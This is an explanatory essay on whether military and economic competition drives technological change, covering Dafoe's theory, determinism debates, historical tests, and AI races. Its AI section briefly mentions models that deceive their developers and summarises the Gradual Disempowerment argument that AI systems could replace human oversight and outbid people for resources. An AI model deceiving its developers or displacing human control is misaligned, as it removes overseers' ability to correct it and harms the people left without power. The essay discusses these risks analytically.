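# Military and economic competition as a driver of AI development and as a possible brake on it

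## Who controls technological change?

Military-economic adaptationism is the theory that intense, prolonged military or economic competition makes societies evolve towards whatever technology and organisation wins. The political scientist Allan Dafoe named the theory in *On Technological Determinism* in 2015. If it is right, a government or company that would rather move slowly with a powerful technology has little choice, because faster rivals will take its markets or threaten its independence. The theory now matters in practice because of artificial intelligence (AI). People who defend the speed of AI development often argue that competition leaves no room to slow down, and people who want it to slow need to know whether that is true.

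The theory belongs to an older argument about who or what steers technological change. Technological determinism is a family of views that stress how far technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Social constructivism is the view that the interests and interpretations of social groups decide how a technology develops. Few scholars hold either in a pure form. Determinism contains two claims, and it is possible to accept one without the other. The first is that inventions follow one another in an order nobody chooses, and the second is that each invention then remakes the society that adopts it. Karl Marx expressed the second claim in 1847 when he paired the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist, though scholars still disagree about whether he meant it as a law of history. In softer versions of determinism, a society's circumstances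 affect which inventions it adopts and what effects they have there.

### Technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping case for determinism. His main book on the subject was published in 1954 and appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. He used the term "technique" for any method that people choose because it is the most efficient, including filing systems and propaganda campaigns as well as machine tools. Ellul argued that once efficiency is the only test, choosing between methods becomes a calculation that gives the same result whoever performs it, so people still make decisions but their decisions no longer affect the outcome.

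Critics usually answer with the American environmental movement, which won a federal Environmental Protection Agency and a Clean Air Act within a decade of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962). Ellul did not deny that campaigns win such victories, but he claimed that individual victories do not change the overall direction of technological change. This reply answers the counterexample but makes it hard to say what evidence would ever count against his claim.

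The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, covered a longer history and left more room for choice. He held that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small in scale, relies on human skill and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer who uses it. Authoritarian technics organises people and things from a centre. It began with the kings of the fourth millennium BC, whose work gangs, armies and bureaucracies were in effect machines with human parts. These machines were powerful but fragile. Villages resisted them, a break in the chain of command could bring them down, and even the Roman Empire found it expedient to leave conquered peoples a good deal of self-government. Mumford argued that automation has removed the worst of these weaknesses, the dependence on people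 who might disobey.

Mumford thought free people accept such a system because it offers them a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may claim goods that only a few once enjoyed, on condition that they ask for nothing the system does not provide and take everything it does. In his view, even the managers and scientists at the top are caught in the system. He traced the danger to human compulsions older than the wheel, not to any particular invention, and called his essay a warning rather than a prediction. He wanted people to cut the system back, for instance by redesigning cities for walkers. National budgets leaned towards weapons of total destruction, which he attributed to irrationality and the appetite for power. Competition offers a different explanation, in which each government may have good reasons to arm, given what the others are doing.

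In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner traced the idea of technology out of control through the history of political thought. He was not a simple determinist. He thought people commonly sleepwalk into new ways of living, without asking what else a new device will change, and he called this somnambulism. In a 1980 essay, he argued that artefacts can have politics built into them. In his famous example, he claimed that the planner Robert Moses specified low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses and the poor and black New Yorkers who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, pointing out that the rules barred buses from the parkways whatever the height of the bridges. Winner's argument that some technologies require a particular kind of authority from anyone who has them is more relevant here. A state with an atomic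 bomb, for example, needs a closed and rigid chain of command to manage it, whatever its constitution.

### The turn against determinism

Historians and sociologists of technology turned against accounts like Ellul's largely because of what they found when they studied particular machines. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as their main example. Athletic young men of the 1870s prized the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and danger, while many women and older riders considered it unsafe. Makers tried one design after another, and for years it was unclear which would prevail. When the air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, sporting cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win races. Pinch and Bijker took the episode as evidence that groups with different ideas of what a bicycle is for decide what form it takes. It can also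 be read as evidence that competition shapes technology, since race results overcame the cyclists' doubts.

After the Second World War, American industry had two ways to automate a machine tool. One was to record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back. The other, numerical control, used a program written in an office. Numerical control won, and its backers presented it as plain technical progress. The historian David Noble argued in 1984 that it won because the Air Force paid for it and because managers wanted to move skill, and with it control, off the shop floor. His account challenges the view that the best machine prevails unaided, but it is much weaker evidence against the view that competition drives technological change, because the Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts during an arms race.

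Critics also objected to determinism on political grounds. Taylor Dotson (2015), writing from within science and technology studies, treats its antidemocratic slant as something the field has long recognised. Citizens who believe that a technology is unavoidable have no reason to argue about whether to have it. Dotson makes the same criticism of "permissionless innovation", a doctrine popular in Silicon Valley that inventors should be free to experiment by default. The objection explains well how the belief affects people, but it does not show whether the belief is false, and a society that wrongly thinks it is free to refuse a technology can also come to harm.

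By the end of the century, scholars mostly used "determinist" to describe each other rather than themselves. Dafoe searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading journals on technology and society and reviewed the twenty highest-ranked references from each. In his judgement, mostly critics use the term, and they use it to dismiss a group of claims, some of which deserve a hearing. Sixty references is a small sample, and the search would miss authors who make determinist arguments under another name, as they have good reason to do if the term has become an insult.

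The field's verdict on technological determinism should perhaps carry less weight in a question about military rivalry than its long history suggests, because the scholars who argued longest about determinism and those who knew most about war mostly worked apart. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that military historians have generally avoided the concept, although they can fall into tacitly determinist explanations, and that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. One exception to this separation is Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who wrote a history of nuclear missile guidance to show that ever greater accuracy was not a natural line of progress.

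### Why the distance of the observer matters

Some of the disagreement comes from the scale at which scholars study technological change. The historian Thomas Misa pointed out in 1988 that scholars who cover long periods and whole societies tend to find determinism, while those who follow one firm or one decade tend to find choice. Dafoe builds on this by treating the scale of analysis as a scope condition, a circumstance that must hold for a theory to apply, so determinist and constructivist findings may each be correct at their own scale.

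He uses road traffic to show that two different views of the same events can both be correct. A passenger sees the driver decide when to leave, which lane to take and whether to let another car in. From a helicopter, the same morning's traffic looks mechanical, and an engineer who knows the road's capacity and the time of day can forecast the jam without knowing anything about the drivers.

Technological change can look inevitable in broad histories and chosen in close studies, partly because independent choices average out across large groups. If 10,000 commuters each toss a coin to choose between two roads, about 5,000 will take each road, and the number will seldom differ from that by more than 100. But choices about technology often depend on one another. Where each buyer wants the machine that other buyers already own, a few early purchases can swing the whole market, and close studies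 catch this effect where broad histories miss it. Both kinds of study are also biased. Over centuries, losing designs drop out of the record, which makes the survivors look inevitable, while historians who work close up are drawn to contested decisions, where choice is easiest to see.

The argument from levels reconciles the two camps, but it does not prove determinism true, even in the long run. It also leaves open how long the long run is. A pressure that prevails over three centuries may leave one generation free to refuse a technology, and a ten-year delay, though negligible in world history, may be all that the technology's opponents wanted. The size of the unit also matters, because one country can abstain permanently while the world as a whole goes ahead.

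### Explanations that need no competition

A technology can escape control even where nobody is competing. Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied electric power networks, called one way this happens technological momentum. While a technology is young, people can still decide what it will be and how far it will spread. As it matures, it gathers factories, trained staff, investors, regulations and habits, which all make it harder to change course. Hughes developed the idea by studying the German chemical industry. BASF had mastered high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia, and its engineers and managers looked for other uses for it, first in methanol and then in petrol made from coal. The petrol could not match the price of natural oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. In Hughes's account, the commitments the firm had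 built up over decades helped lead it to accept the guarantee.

Unintended consequences are effects that nobody chose and few foresaw. Households bought cars one at a time, for sensible reasons and without any rival power forcing them to, and ended up in cities where it is hard to live without one. In 1964, Mumford complained that a glut of cars was destroying cities.

These causes call for different remedies. A society can keep control by acting early if the problem is momentum, and better foresight helps if the problem is unintended consequences. If military-economic adaptationism is right, neither remedy is enough under strong and lasting competition, because a society may foresee the harm, act in good time and still give in for fear of a rival that did not hold back. A case therefore supports the theory only if people saw what was coming, wanted to refuse, and gave in because of a competitor.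 If a technology was merely hard to stop, any of these causes could explain why.

### The terms of the argument about AI

AI has revived the old dispute over technological determinism, often among people who have never heard the term. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* uses as its example a twelve-minute video, "AI could wipe out the working class", which the American senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Sanders never mentions technological determinism, but a warning like his raises the same question of how much control anyone has over which technologies arrive.

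The argument centres on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little as it processes enormous quantities of text and other data. The finished model can write, program and operate other software, and the same model may serve a hospital, an advertising agency and an army. Military and economic competition are therefore harder to separate for AI than they were for missiles or bicycles.

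Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. More compute lets them train larger models on more data, and performance has tended to improve fairly regularly as they have done so. It also lets a trained model serve more users or work longer on a hard problem. Ideas and data cost little to copy, but the American company Nvidia designs most advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. The largest data centres that house these chips draw as much electricity as a city. Governments can therefore control chips, power and land more easily than ideas, whether they want to speed up AI development or slow it down.

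The expense keeps the number of developers small. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build frontier models in the United States, and the best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. States built the first atomic bombs in their own programmes, but they compete over AI largely through these private companies, which also have to consider their own competitors and investors. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.

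Finally, development is building and training a model, and deployment is putting it to use, inside the company or outside. Slowing one need not slow the other. OpenAI finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after months of testing. Later that spring, OpenAI withdrew its chatbot ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. This had no visible effect on the development of its next model. But sales help to pay for chips, so a long ban in large markets would eventually reduce the training budget. A company can also deploy a model internally, for example to write code for its successor, long before any customer sees it. Rules about products may therefore do little to slow a race between developers. Limits on training would slow the race itself, but a determined competitor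 would also gain most by ignoring them.

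## How does competition take choice away, according to the theory?

Dafoe's theory takes the problem of a developer that ignores a limit on training and extends it to whole societies over decades or centuries. In 1962 the historian Lynn White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe accepted the image in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, people invent and choose as they like, but some choices bring wealth or strength, and everyone who chose differently then has to live beside richer or stronger neighbours. This explanation does not require machines to have a will of their own.

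### Variation and spread

The argument has the same form as Darwin's, but with sociotechnical systems in place of organisms. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the skills, organisations, laws and habits people need to use it. A railway, for example, includes its signalmen, its timetable and the law that lets it buy land from unwilling owners. Societies develop different systems for the reasons constructivists study, such as taste, religion, politics and accident. Some systems spread faster than others because the societies that have them grow or conquer, or because other societies copy them. Over time, the systems that spread best become the most common, whether or not anybody wanted that.

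Dafoe calls the general form of this argument sociotechnical selectionism. It leaves open what makes a system spread. The cause may be riders' tastes, so constructivist accounts fit inside the general theory as special cases. Military-economic adaptationism is the special case in which wealth and military strength determine which systems spread. In the 2025 interview, Dafoe described several layers of selection. The lowest is psychology and culture, where two friends who want to build something odd in a garage need to satisfy only themselves. If they want it to spread everywhere, they need money, so they face economic competition. Military competition is the next layer, because a rich society that cannot defend itself may lose its wealth. He put the natural environment at the top, since a society may beat all its rivals and still exhaust the land it lives on.

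The theory applies only if competition is intense enough that a society which falls behind loses resources or independence, and lasts long enough for advantages to build up. Technology must also make new arrangements possible, and some of those arrangements must give an economic or military advantage. If they all work equally well, as driving on the left or the right does, even intense competition doesn't favor any of them.

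An invented example shows what Dafoe expects when the conditions do hold. A hundred trading states of equal size surround one sea. One of them develops a ship that is better at both trade and war, but the ship requires state dockyards and a heavy tax to pay for them, and the other ninety-nine states hate heavy taxes. According to the theory, the new arrangement spreads as the state with the dockyards takes over trade routes and perhaps a few islands. The other states also adapt by building dockyards and giving up the low taxes they prefer. If bigger fleets keep winning for decades, ships, dockyards and taxes all grow steadily, even though nobody planned this trend. The trend depends on the same trait winning every time. If the advantage alternated between big ships and small fast ones, competition would be just as harsh, but there would be no long-term trend.

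If campaigners in such a world persuade one state to close its dockyards, its neighbours take its trade, its merchants complain, and it reopens them a few years later. Dafoe made the general point in the interview that history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts, because a system can counteract an effort, sometimes completely. His theory is an attempt to say when that happens.

### How long the pressure takes to work

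The same hundred states can show how quickly an advantage turns into dominance. The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate. Let the economies of the states that adopt the ship grow at a rate *a* each year, and those of the others at a rate *b*. After *t* years, the ratio of the adopters' share of the total to everyone else's has grown by a factor of

e^((a − b)t)

The time adopters take to grow from 1 per cent of the total to 50 per cent depends only on the gap between the two growth rates. Their ratio to non-adopters has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, a 99-fold increase, which takes ln 99, or about 4.6, divided by the gap. That is about 230 years if the gap is 2 percentage points a year, and about 23 years if it is 20.

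A lead of 2 percentage points a year is large by the standards of economic history, and hardly any country has kept one for two centuries. Even so, the adopters in the example would have only 10 per cent of the total after 120 years, and people in any one generation might not notice the change. States without the ship would be ten times richer after 230 years if their economies grew by 1 per cent a year and the adopters' by 3 per cent, although their share of the total would have fallen by half. Whether they should worry depends on the kind of competition they face, because relative decline does not lower their standard of living but could be fatal in a naval war.

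Replacement through faster growth is therefore a slow way for a technology to take over. Peaceful growth could not plausibly produce a gap of 20 points, which would normally require conquest.

Imitation is much quicker than replacement. Suppose that each year every state without the ship examines one other state, picked at random, and that one in five of those that see the ship copy it. In this simple model, copying adds 20 points to the gap in the formula. The adopters reach half the total in about 21 years, although the ship still adds only 2 points to growth. Imitation is quicker because its speed depends on how fast governments can decide, raise money and build, rather than on how fast one group of economies outgrows another. All hundred states may survive with their own flags and languages, but the low-tax way of life that ninety-nine of them preferred will have disappeared.

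Copying, however, is weaker evidence of a real advantage. A government may copy a successful neighbour's dockyards when the neighbour owes its success to a good harbour. Dafoe acknowledged in the interview that communities often imitate those they look up to, who tend to be powerful and rich. This makes it hard to tell whether they copy because of status or competitive need.

### Adapting before any harm is done

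States can also change before a rival has beaten them or even pulled ahead. Dafoe calls adapting in advance to an expected competitive pressure "vicarious selection". The psychologist Donald Campbell developed the idea, and Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, applied it to aircraft design. Engineers test a model wing in a wind tunnel, where bad designs can fail cheaply, instead of building a whole aeroplane and watching it crash. A general staff does something similar for a society when it plays out a war game, as does a finance ministry when it compares its country's industries with those of other countries.

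Most people never see a society destroyed for being backward, which is a difficulty for the theory. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition is pervasive over the long run of history but rare over short periods. Vicarious selection helps with this difficulty, because if governments adapt out of fear, competition can shape what they do during long periods of peace.

His example, taken from Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Before the First World War, Britain generated its power in small local stations. London alone had about seventy, supplying current at ten different frequencies. An Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out the private companies in their areas after a fixed period, which discouraged anyone from building networks that crossed town boundaries. Engineers knew the advantages of large systems from Berlin and Chicago, and one company already ran a regional network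 around Newcastle. But according to Hughes, the British valued local government and distrusted big private monopolies, and small stations suited those preferences.

Then the war came. Munitions factories needed far more power while coal and equipment were scarce, and a set of isolated stations wasted both, because each had to keep its own spare capacity. The government urged neighbouring suppliers to connect their systems. In 1919 Parliament set up a body of Electricity Commissioners to reorganise supply, and in 1926 it created the Central Electricity Board, which built the national grid. Dafoe reads this as the story of an arrangement that fitted the country's politics and lasted until conflict made it too expensive. (In the 2025 interview he placed the change in the Second World War, but the grid was already running by then.)

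The case meets much of the standard set by the theory. The British knew about the alternative, preferred what they had, and moved away from it under the pressure of war. The dates fit the theory less well, because the 1919 Act gave the commissioners little power to compel anybody, and Parliament created the Board eight years after the fighting had stopped. A defender of the theory can answer that Britain was by then preparing for industrial competition with Germany and the United States, which would make the grid a good example of vicarious selection. But cheap electricity would have appealed even to a country with no rivals, because households like lower bills. War exposed the disadvantages of a political preference, but it is uncertain how much of the later change was due to competition and how much to the wish for cheap power.

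A deeper problem with vicarious selection is that a government responding to a threat that has not arrived acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. A navy that wants a larger budget, for example, has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's fleet. Dafoe conceded in the interview that someone could equally well attribute such behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. A government facing a real threat has little choice, but one facing an imaginary threat only thinks it has no choice and could safely refuse to respond. Cabinet minutes look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about the rival as well as about the people who feared it.

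### Where the pressure is weaker

According to Dafoe, society can control competition most easily when the competitors live under a shared law, and least easily when the competition is war between strangers. In 1919, for instance, France banned night work in bakeries. A baker who gave up night work alone would have lost the breakfast trade to the shop across the street, but the ban applied to both shops. They still competed, but neither lost business to the other by letting its workers sleep. Companies in different countries have no common parliament to impose such a ban, though their governments may agree on a rule. States at war have even fewer ways to limit competition, and if they share no customs and expect no later dealings, they may lack even the informal limits that old enemies sometimes respect.

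The label "military-economic" obscures this difference. Much economic competition takes place under laws that a government made and can change, so the strength of a company's claim that competition leaves it no choice depends heavily on whether its main rivals are subject to the same legislature.

Dafoe also stresses that small relative advantages can matter, because in a winner-take-all contest a competitor only has to be slightly better than its opponent. A technology can therefore spread everywhere while making everyone worse off. Suppose the dockyards cost each of the hundred states a tenth of its income and provide only an advantage over states without them. The first few adopters gain. Once all hundred states have dockyards, none is safer than before and all are a tenth poorer, but a state that closed its own would be vulnerable to the rest. Small advantages also explain why competitors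 may resist safeguards that look minor to an outsider. Six months of sea trials is short compared with the life of a ship, but an admiral who expects war in the spring will still refuse the delay.

A rival's lead takes away a state's choice only if the rival can use it, though. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and asked whether it really chooses its housing policy for fear of an invasion. A state with strong defences can fall some way behind and still be safe. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, as he had also concluded in 2015, and said the growth of a more global culture had changed things too. He added that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics. That is surely true, but it supports only the weaker claim that people are afraid of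 falling behind. It doesn't show that a country which ignored the warnings would come to harm.

Taken literally, the theory implies that modern societies have more freedom over technology than their ancestors had, at least where the pressure is military. It also concerns prolonged competition. A rivalry that has lasted ten years may push governments very hard before any selection has had time to occur, in which case most of its effect must come through imitation and fear.

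### Could any evidence count against the theory?

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that many of their colleagues assumed every feature of an organism must be there because it is useful and then invented the use, much as Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* explain how the leopard got his spots. Dafoe's theory is open to the same objection, because a defender can credit any arrangement that has survived with some advantage after the event. If a society refuses a technology and prospers, the defender can reply that competition was not intense enough. If it refuses for two centuries and then gives way, the defender counts that as a success for the theory. According to this objection, the theory is compatible with every possible outcome and so explains nothing.

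Dafoe recognises the danger of "just so" stories and takes some precautions against it. He states the conditions under which the theory should hold, so it does not apply to societies without serious rivals. He also insists on a mechanism, and for long-run patterns in history he proposes competition. In the interview he imagined a scientist who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. He argued that colleagues would be wrong to dismiss the pattern merely because nobody can yet explain it, but that they could fairly ask for an explanation. He does not consider smooth trends enough, even one as regular as Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He looked for a society that had deliberately gone against what competition rewarded, so that the pressure would be visible when it arrived. He chose Japan, which turned away from firearms and later modernised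 under foreign threat.

These safeguards rule out the most careless uses of the theory, but they are not sufficient. "Intense" and "prolonged" have no numerical definition, so a defender can still adjust their meaning once the outcome is known. A case chosen because refusal ended in surrender can show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it operates. Estimating that would require looking just as hard for refusals that lasted and measuring the strength of competition independently of the outcome.

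*Technological Change and the International System* comes closer to such a test. It covers states' adoption of technology over the past two hundred years and measures competition by how concentrated power is among a few states. The paper finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated, and that changes in concentration have a "temporally causal" effect on adoption. It also finds that governments' policies to promote new technology are related to worries about rising international competition. The result on adoption is real evidence that competition speeds it, because the result could easily have gone the other way: a single dominant power might have spread technology faster by keeping trade open. It is weaker evidence that competition overrides what people want, since people may welcome the faster adoption of railways or telephones. The evidence is also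 limited because two centuries of one international system contain only a handful of large shifts in the balance of power, however many countries and technologies are studied.

Predicting which arrangements competition will favour is harder still. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who had to pay for wars built stronger machinery for extracting money and men, and a common conclusion is that war centralises states. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that international competition produces large but decentralised empires in low-density systems, and large, more centralised states in high-density ones, provided that independence is worth having. It also questions Tilly's mechanism, because leaders try to maximise their resources whether or not they face a foreign enemy. This does not refute Dafoe, whose conditions leave open which arrangement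 brings the advantage, but it does mean that fierce competition alone is not enough to show that a particular institution will win.

### The theory restated for AI

By 2025 Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's frontier models. The idea that races are hard to stop is obviously useful to a company in one, though he had published the theory long before he joined. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he kept the theory's main claim, that a group that uses a new technology to its advantage eventually forces others to follow or lose resources, and explained more fully what people can still hope to steer.

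Part of what he said about AI has nothing to do with competition. The mathematical ideas behind training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, he noted, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and someone was bound to find out what the ideas could do. A breakthrough therefore cannot come much before the hardware is ready and is unlikely to come much later. This is the older determinist claim that inventions follow one another in a set order, and it could be true even in a world without rivals.

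Dafoe responded to the familiar complaint that talk of inevitability discourages citizens. He argued that a naive picture of what is possible also does people a disservice, because it leads them to put energy into efforts that the system will cancel out. He was more hopeful, within limits, about changing the order in which technologies arrive. Someone could in principle have invented the seat belt before the car, and AI safety research attempts the equivalent. To succeed, a person has to find two workable paths, foresee where each leads, and do something that others would not have done anyway.

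That last requirement is stricter than it looks, because companies have commercial reasons to work on some kinds of safety too. Dafoe's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI helped to develop it, and it made chatbots useful. Without those researchers, he suggested, companies might have produced something similar about two years later. Even two years could matter a great deal if the dangerous period is short. He still thought safety research an excellent investment, and advised people to choose problems that the market would not solve in time, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers.

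Dafoe's explanation of why he went to work at DeepMind also seems to conflict with the theory. He said that at pivotal moments in history a lot depends on the ideas and even the character of a few individuals, and that AI is probably the most important development in history. The two views are compatible if competition sets the general direction and individuals determine the timing, the safeguards and who gets there first. But then the theory is least useful at pivotal moments, when people most want guidance, and anyone who quotes it to show that the leaders of AI companies have no real choice is leaving out Dafoe's belief that individuals matter at such moments.

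Dafoe also did not treat competition as permanent. He argued that if the world could coordinate, people could limit even imperfectly controlled AI to situations where it was safe to use. Without coordination, great powers might use even perfectly obedient AI systems against one another. In the terms of the 2015 paper, coordination would remove the competition that the rest of the theory depends on, though Dafoe did not claim that coordinating would be easy.

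### What competition does to human welfare

The theory doesn't imply that the winning arrangements are good for people. Dafoe mentioned the spread of agriculture, which probably worsened the typical person's health and welfare for a very long time. In other periods, strong states treated their people better than weak ones did, and competition may have been part of the reason.

*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), applies the argument to the internal structure of states, examining how competitive pressure and technology affect it. "Anarchy" here means, as in international relations, the absence of any authority above states. The argument can be extended to welfare. If competition selects institutions as well as weapons, then public schools and broad political rights may have spread partly because they made states stronger. A technology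 that changed what makes a state strong could weaken the case for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could be such a technology. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. The paper considers this dependence the more important reason, though it is hard to notice because it has always been there. Labour has received about 60 per cent of national income in the United States for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the country's economy. Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because businesses need their work.

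Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to one that lets AI systems decide, and managers who resist will lose their positions to managers who do not. Some of the change comes early, as in vicarious selection. When employers and students expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years on training for it, so fewer people have the skill and the machine becomes more necessary.

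Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about governments. Following Tilly, they argue that a major reason states educated their citizens and gave them rights was that states needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Ideologies that ruined their believers have tended to disappear along with them, but this safeguard would be lost if AI systems could keep such ideologies going by themselves. The economy, culture and the state also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and opinions, so a society cannot count on politics to repair harm done in the economy.

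In the theory's milder outcome, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but lose control of decisions about most of the economy. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If a few essential jobs still required humans, the people who could do them would keep a good deal of bargaining power, and governments would still need to keep them content. Oil states offer a partial test of the claim about revenue. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil and gas, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government, which fits the argument. Norway also has great oil wealth but is a secure democracy. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still needs its people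 to staff its hospitals, run its ministries and defend its borders. Its experience suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue, but it doesn't show what would happen if a government no longer needed its people for anything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also combines two dangers that call for different responses. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people, and a binding agreement between rivals could relieve that pressure. A state could also stop needing its citizens, which would be a danger even under a single world government with no rivals. Laws that guarantee people an income and a vote might protect them under such a government, but in a competitive world those laws would cost money that a less generous rival could spend on chips or weapons.

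## Does long-run history bear the theory out?

If competition shapes societies as Dafoe describes, large and costly forms of government should have appeared first where war was most intense and spread from there. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, has tested this prediction quantitatively. He and his colleagues studied the growth of states rather than technology as such, but a state with paid officials and cavalry is a good example of a sociotechnical system.

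### Where large states arose

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The simulation begins with small farming societies on a realistic map. They can acquire institutions that help large numbers of strangers live together, such as a bureaucracy, but these require a lot of resources, and a society at peace tends to lose them. War favours these institutions because societies that have them usually beat their neighbours, and the losers often adopt them. How intense war becomes depends on the terrain and on how far military technologies such as chariots and cavalry have spread from the Eurasian steppe.

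The researchers compared the simulated states with a record of where large states existed. The model explained 65 per cent of the variance between places in how much of the time a large state ruled them. When they removed the spread of military technology, the figure fell to 16 per cent. That drop is the most impressive part of the result, because it means geography alone could not explain the differences as well.

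A simulation like this can show that its assumptions are enough to reproduce the map, but other assumptions might reproduce it too. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) pointed out several faults in the 2013 model. The model's steppe peoples threaten everyone from 1500 BC, centuries before mounted cavalry had spread across the steppe. It also produces thousands of tiny states absent from the historical record and misses the sudden growth of empires after 600 BC.

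In Bennett's own model, a state's warriors push its borders outwards until distance or a strong neighbour stops them. But the number of warriors keeps growing, and as it nears the limit the land can support, they split into factions and fight a civil war. Nomads with cavalry push nearby states to improve their armies, and those stronger armies then threaten the states behind them. The model explained 73 per cent of the variance. Rivals absorbed about 70 per cent of its states, but all the largest empires broke up from within.

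An earlier version of Bennett's model left out nomads and instead doubled every state's military efficiency in 700 BC. It still explained 60 per cent of the variance. Three models with quite different mechanisms therefore score between 60 and 73 per cent, and the scores alone cannot show which mechanism is right. States conquer their neighbours in all three, so the comparison does not weaken the case that war mattered. The idea that fear of a stronger rival made states reorganise has less support, because Bennett wrote it into his model as a rule.

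Turchin also helped found Seshat, a database of facts about past societies, such as how many levels of officials they had and whether they used iron weapons. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used it to follow 35 areas in ten world regions over 10,000 years. They tested 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best combination joined productive farming with new military technologies, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, had reached a related result with other statistical methods. In Africa, Europe and Asia, how long a region had farmed and how far it lay from the steppe helped predict where large societies developed.

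These results fit the theory, but the team's measure of competition is a weakness. Nobody knows how often most societies of 800 BC went to war, so the researchers use a society's military technologies as a stand-in for the intensity of conflict, according to *blossoms through time*, Complexity Science Hub's online display of the data. But a society might have many kinds of weapon because its neighbours were dangerous, or because it lay on a busy trade route. *Rise of the war machines*, a Seshat study from 2021, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It found that world population, connections between societies, and the arrival of iron and horse riding predicted a society's military technology, while features of the individual state did not.

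Several Seshat researchers have also had to retract a prominent 2019 paper in *Nature*, which reported that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large and complex. They did so in 2021, after critics led by the anthropologist Bret Beheim found that they had treated missing evidence about such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. The finding about war does not depend on treating missing evidence that way, and iron weapons leave clearer traces than beliefs do. But other researchers have done little independent work that could test the finding. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, identifies eight quantitative studies of the evolution of social complexity, and six of them draw on Seshat.

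### Why Europe's rulers kept improving the gun

Bennett's model does badly on Europe after AD 500, where it predicts a few huge empires instead of the many smaller states that existed. Some of those states later conquered much of the world with gunpowder weapons, although the Chinese had invented gunpowder and people fought wars on every continent. The economic historian Philip Hoffman tried to explain this in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He argued that war speeds up military innovation only under particular conditions, which he set out in a tournament model.

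Two rulers consider fighting over a prize worth *P*. To take part, each must pay a fixed cost *b*, for instance to set up a navy and a tax service. Each then buys as much military strength as he likes, at a cost per unit of *c₁* for the first ruler and *c₂* for the second. A ruler who can tax and borrow easily has low costs. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their combined strength. If the second ruler has the higher costs, he will fight only if

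P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

For both rulers to fight when their costs are the same, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost. The minimum rises to nine times the fixed cost if the second ruler's costs are double the first's, and to sixteen times if they are triple. A ruler with a much stronger neighbour therefore stays out, and the neighbour takes the prize without much effort. Two evenly matched rulers who fight will spend half the value of the prize between them, on top of the fixed costs.

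Hoffman then assumed that armies learn by fighting, so the more rulers spend on war, the more chances someone has to discover a better gun or drill. Progress is faster when the technology is young, as gunpowder weapons were in 1500, and when rulers can easily copy one another. He argued that only western Europe met all these conditions for centuries. China's emperors were usually too strong for their neighbours to challenge, and their most dangerous enemies were nomads, against whom early guns were less useful than cavalry. Indian rulers fought constantly in the eighteenth century but found it hard to raise money.

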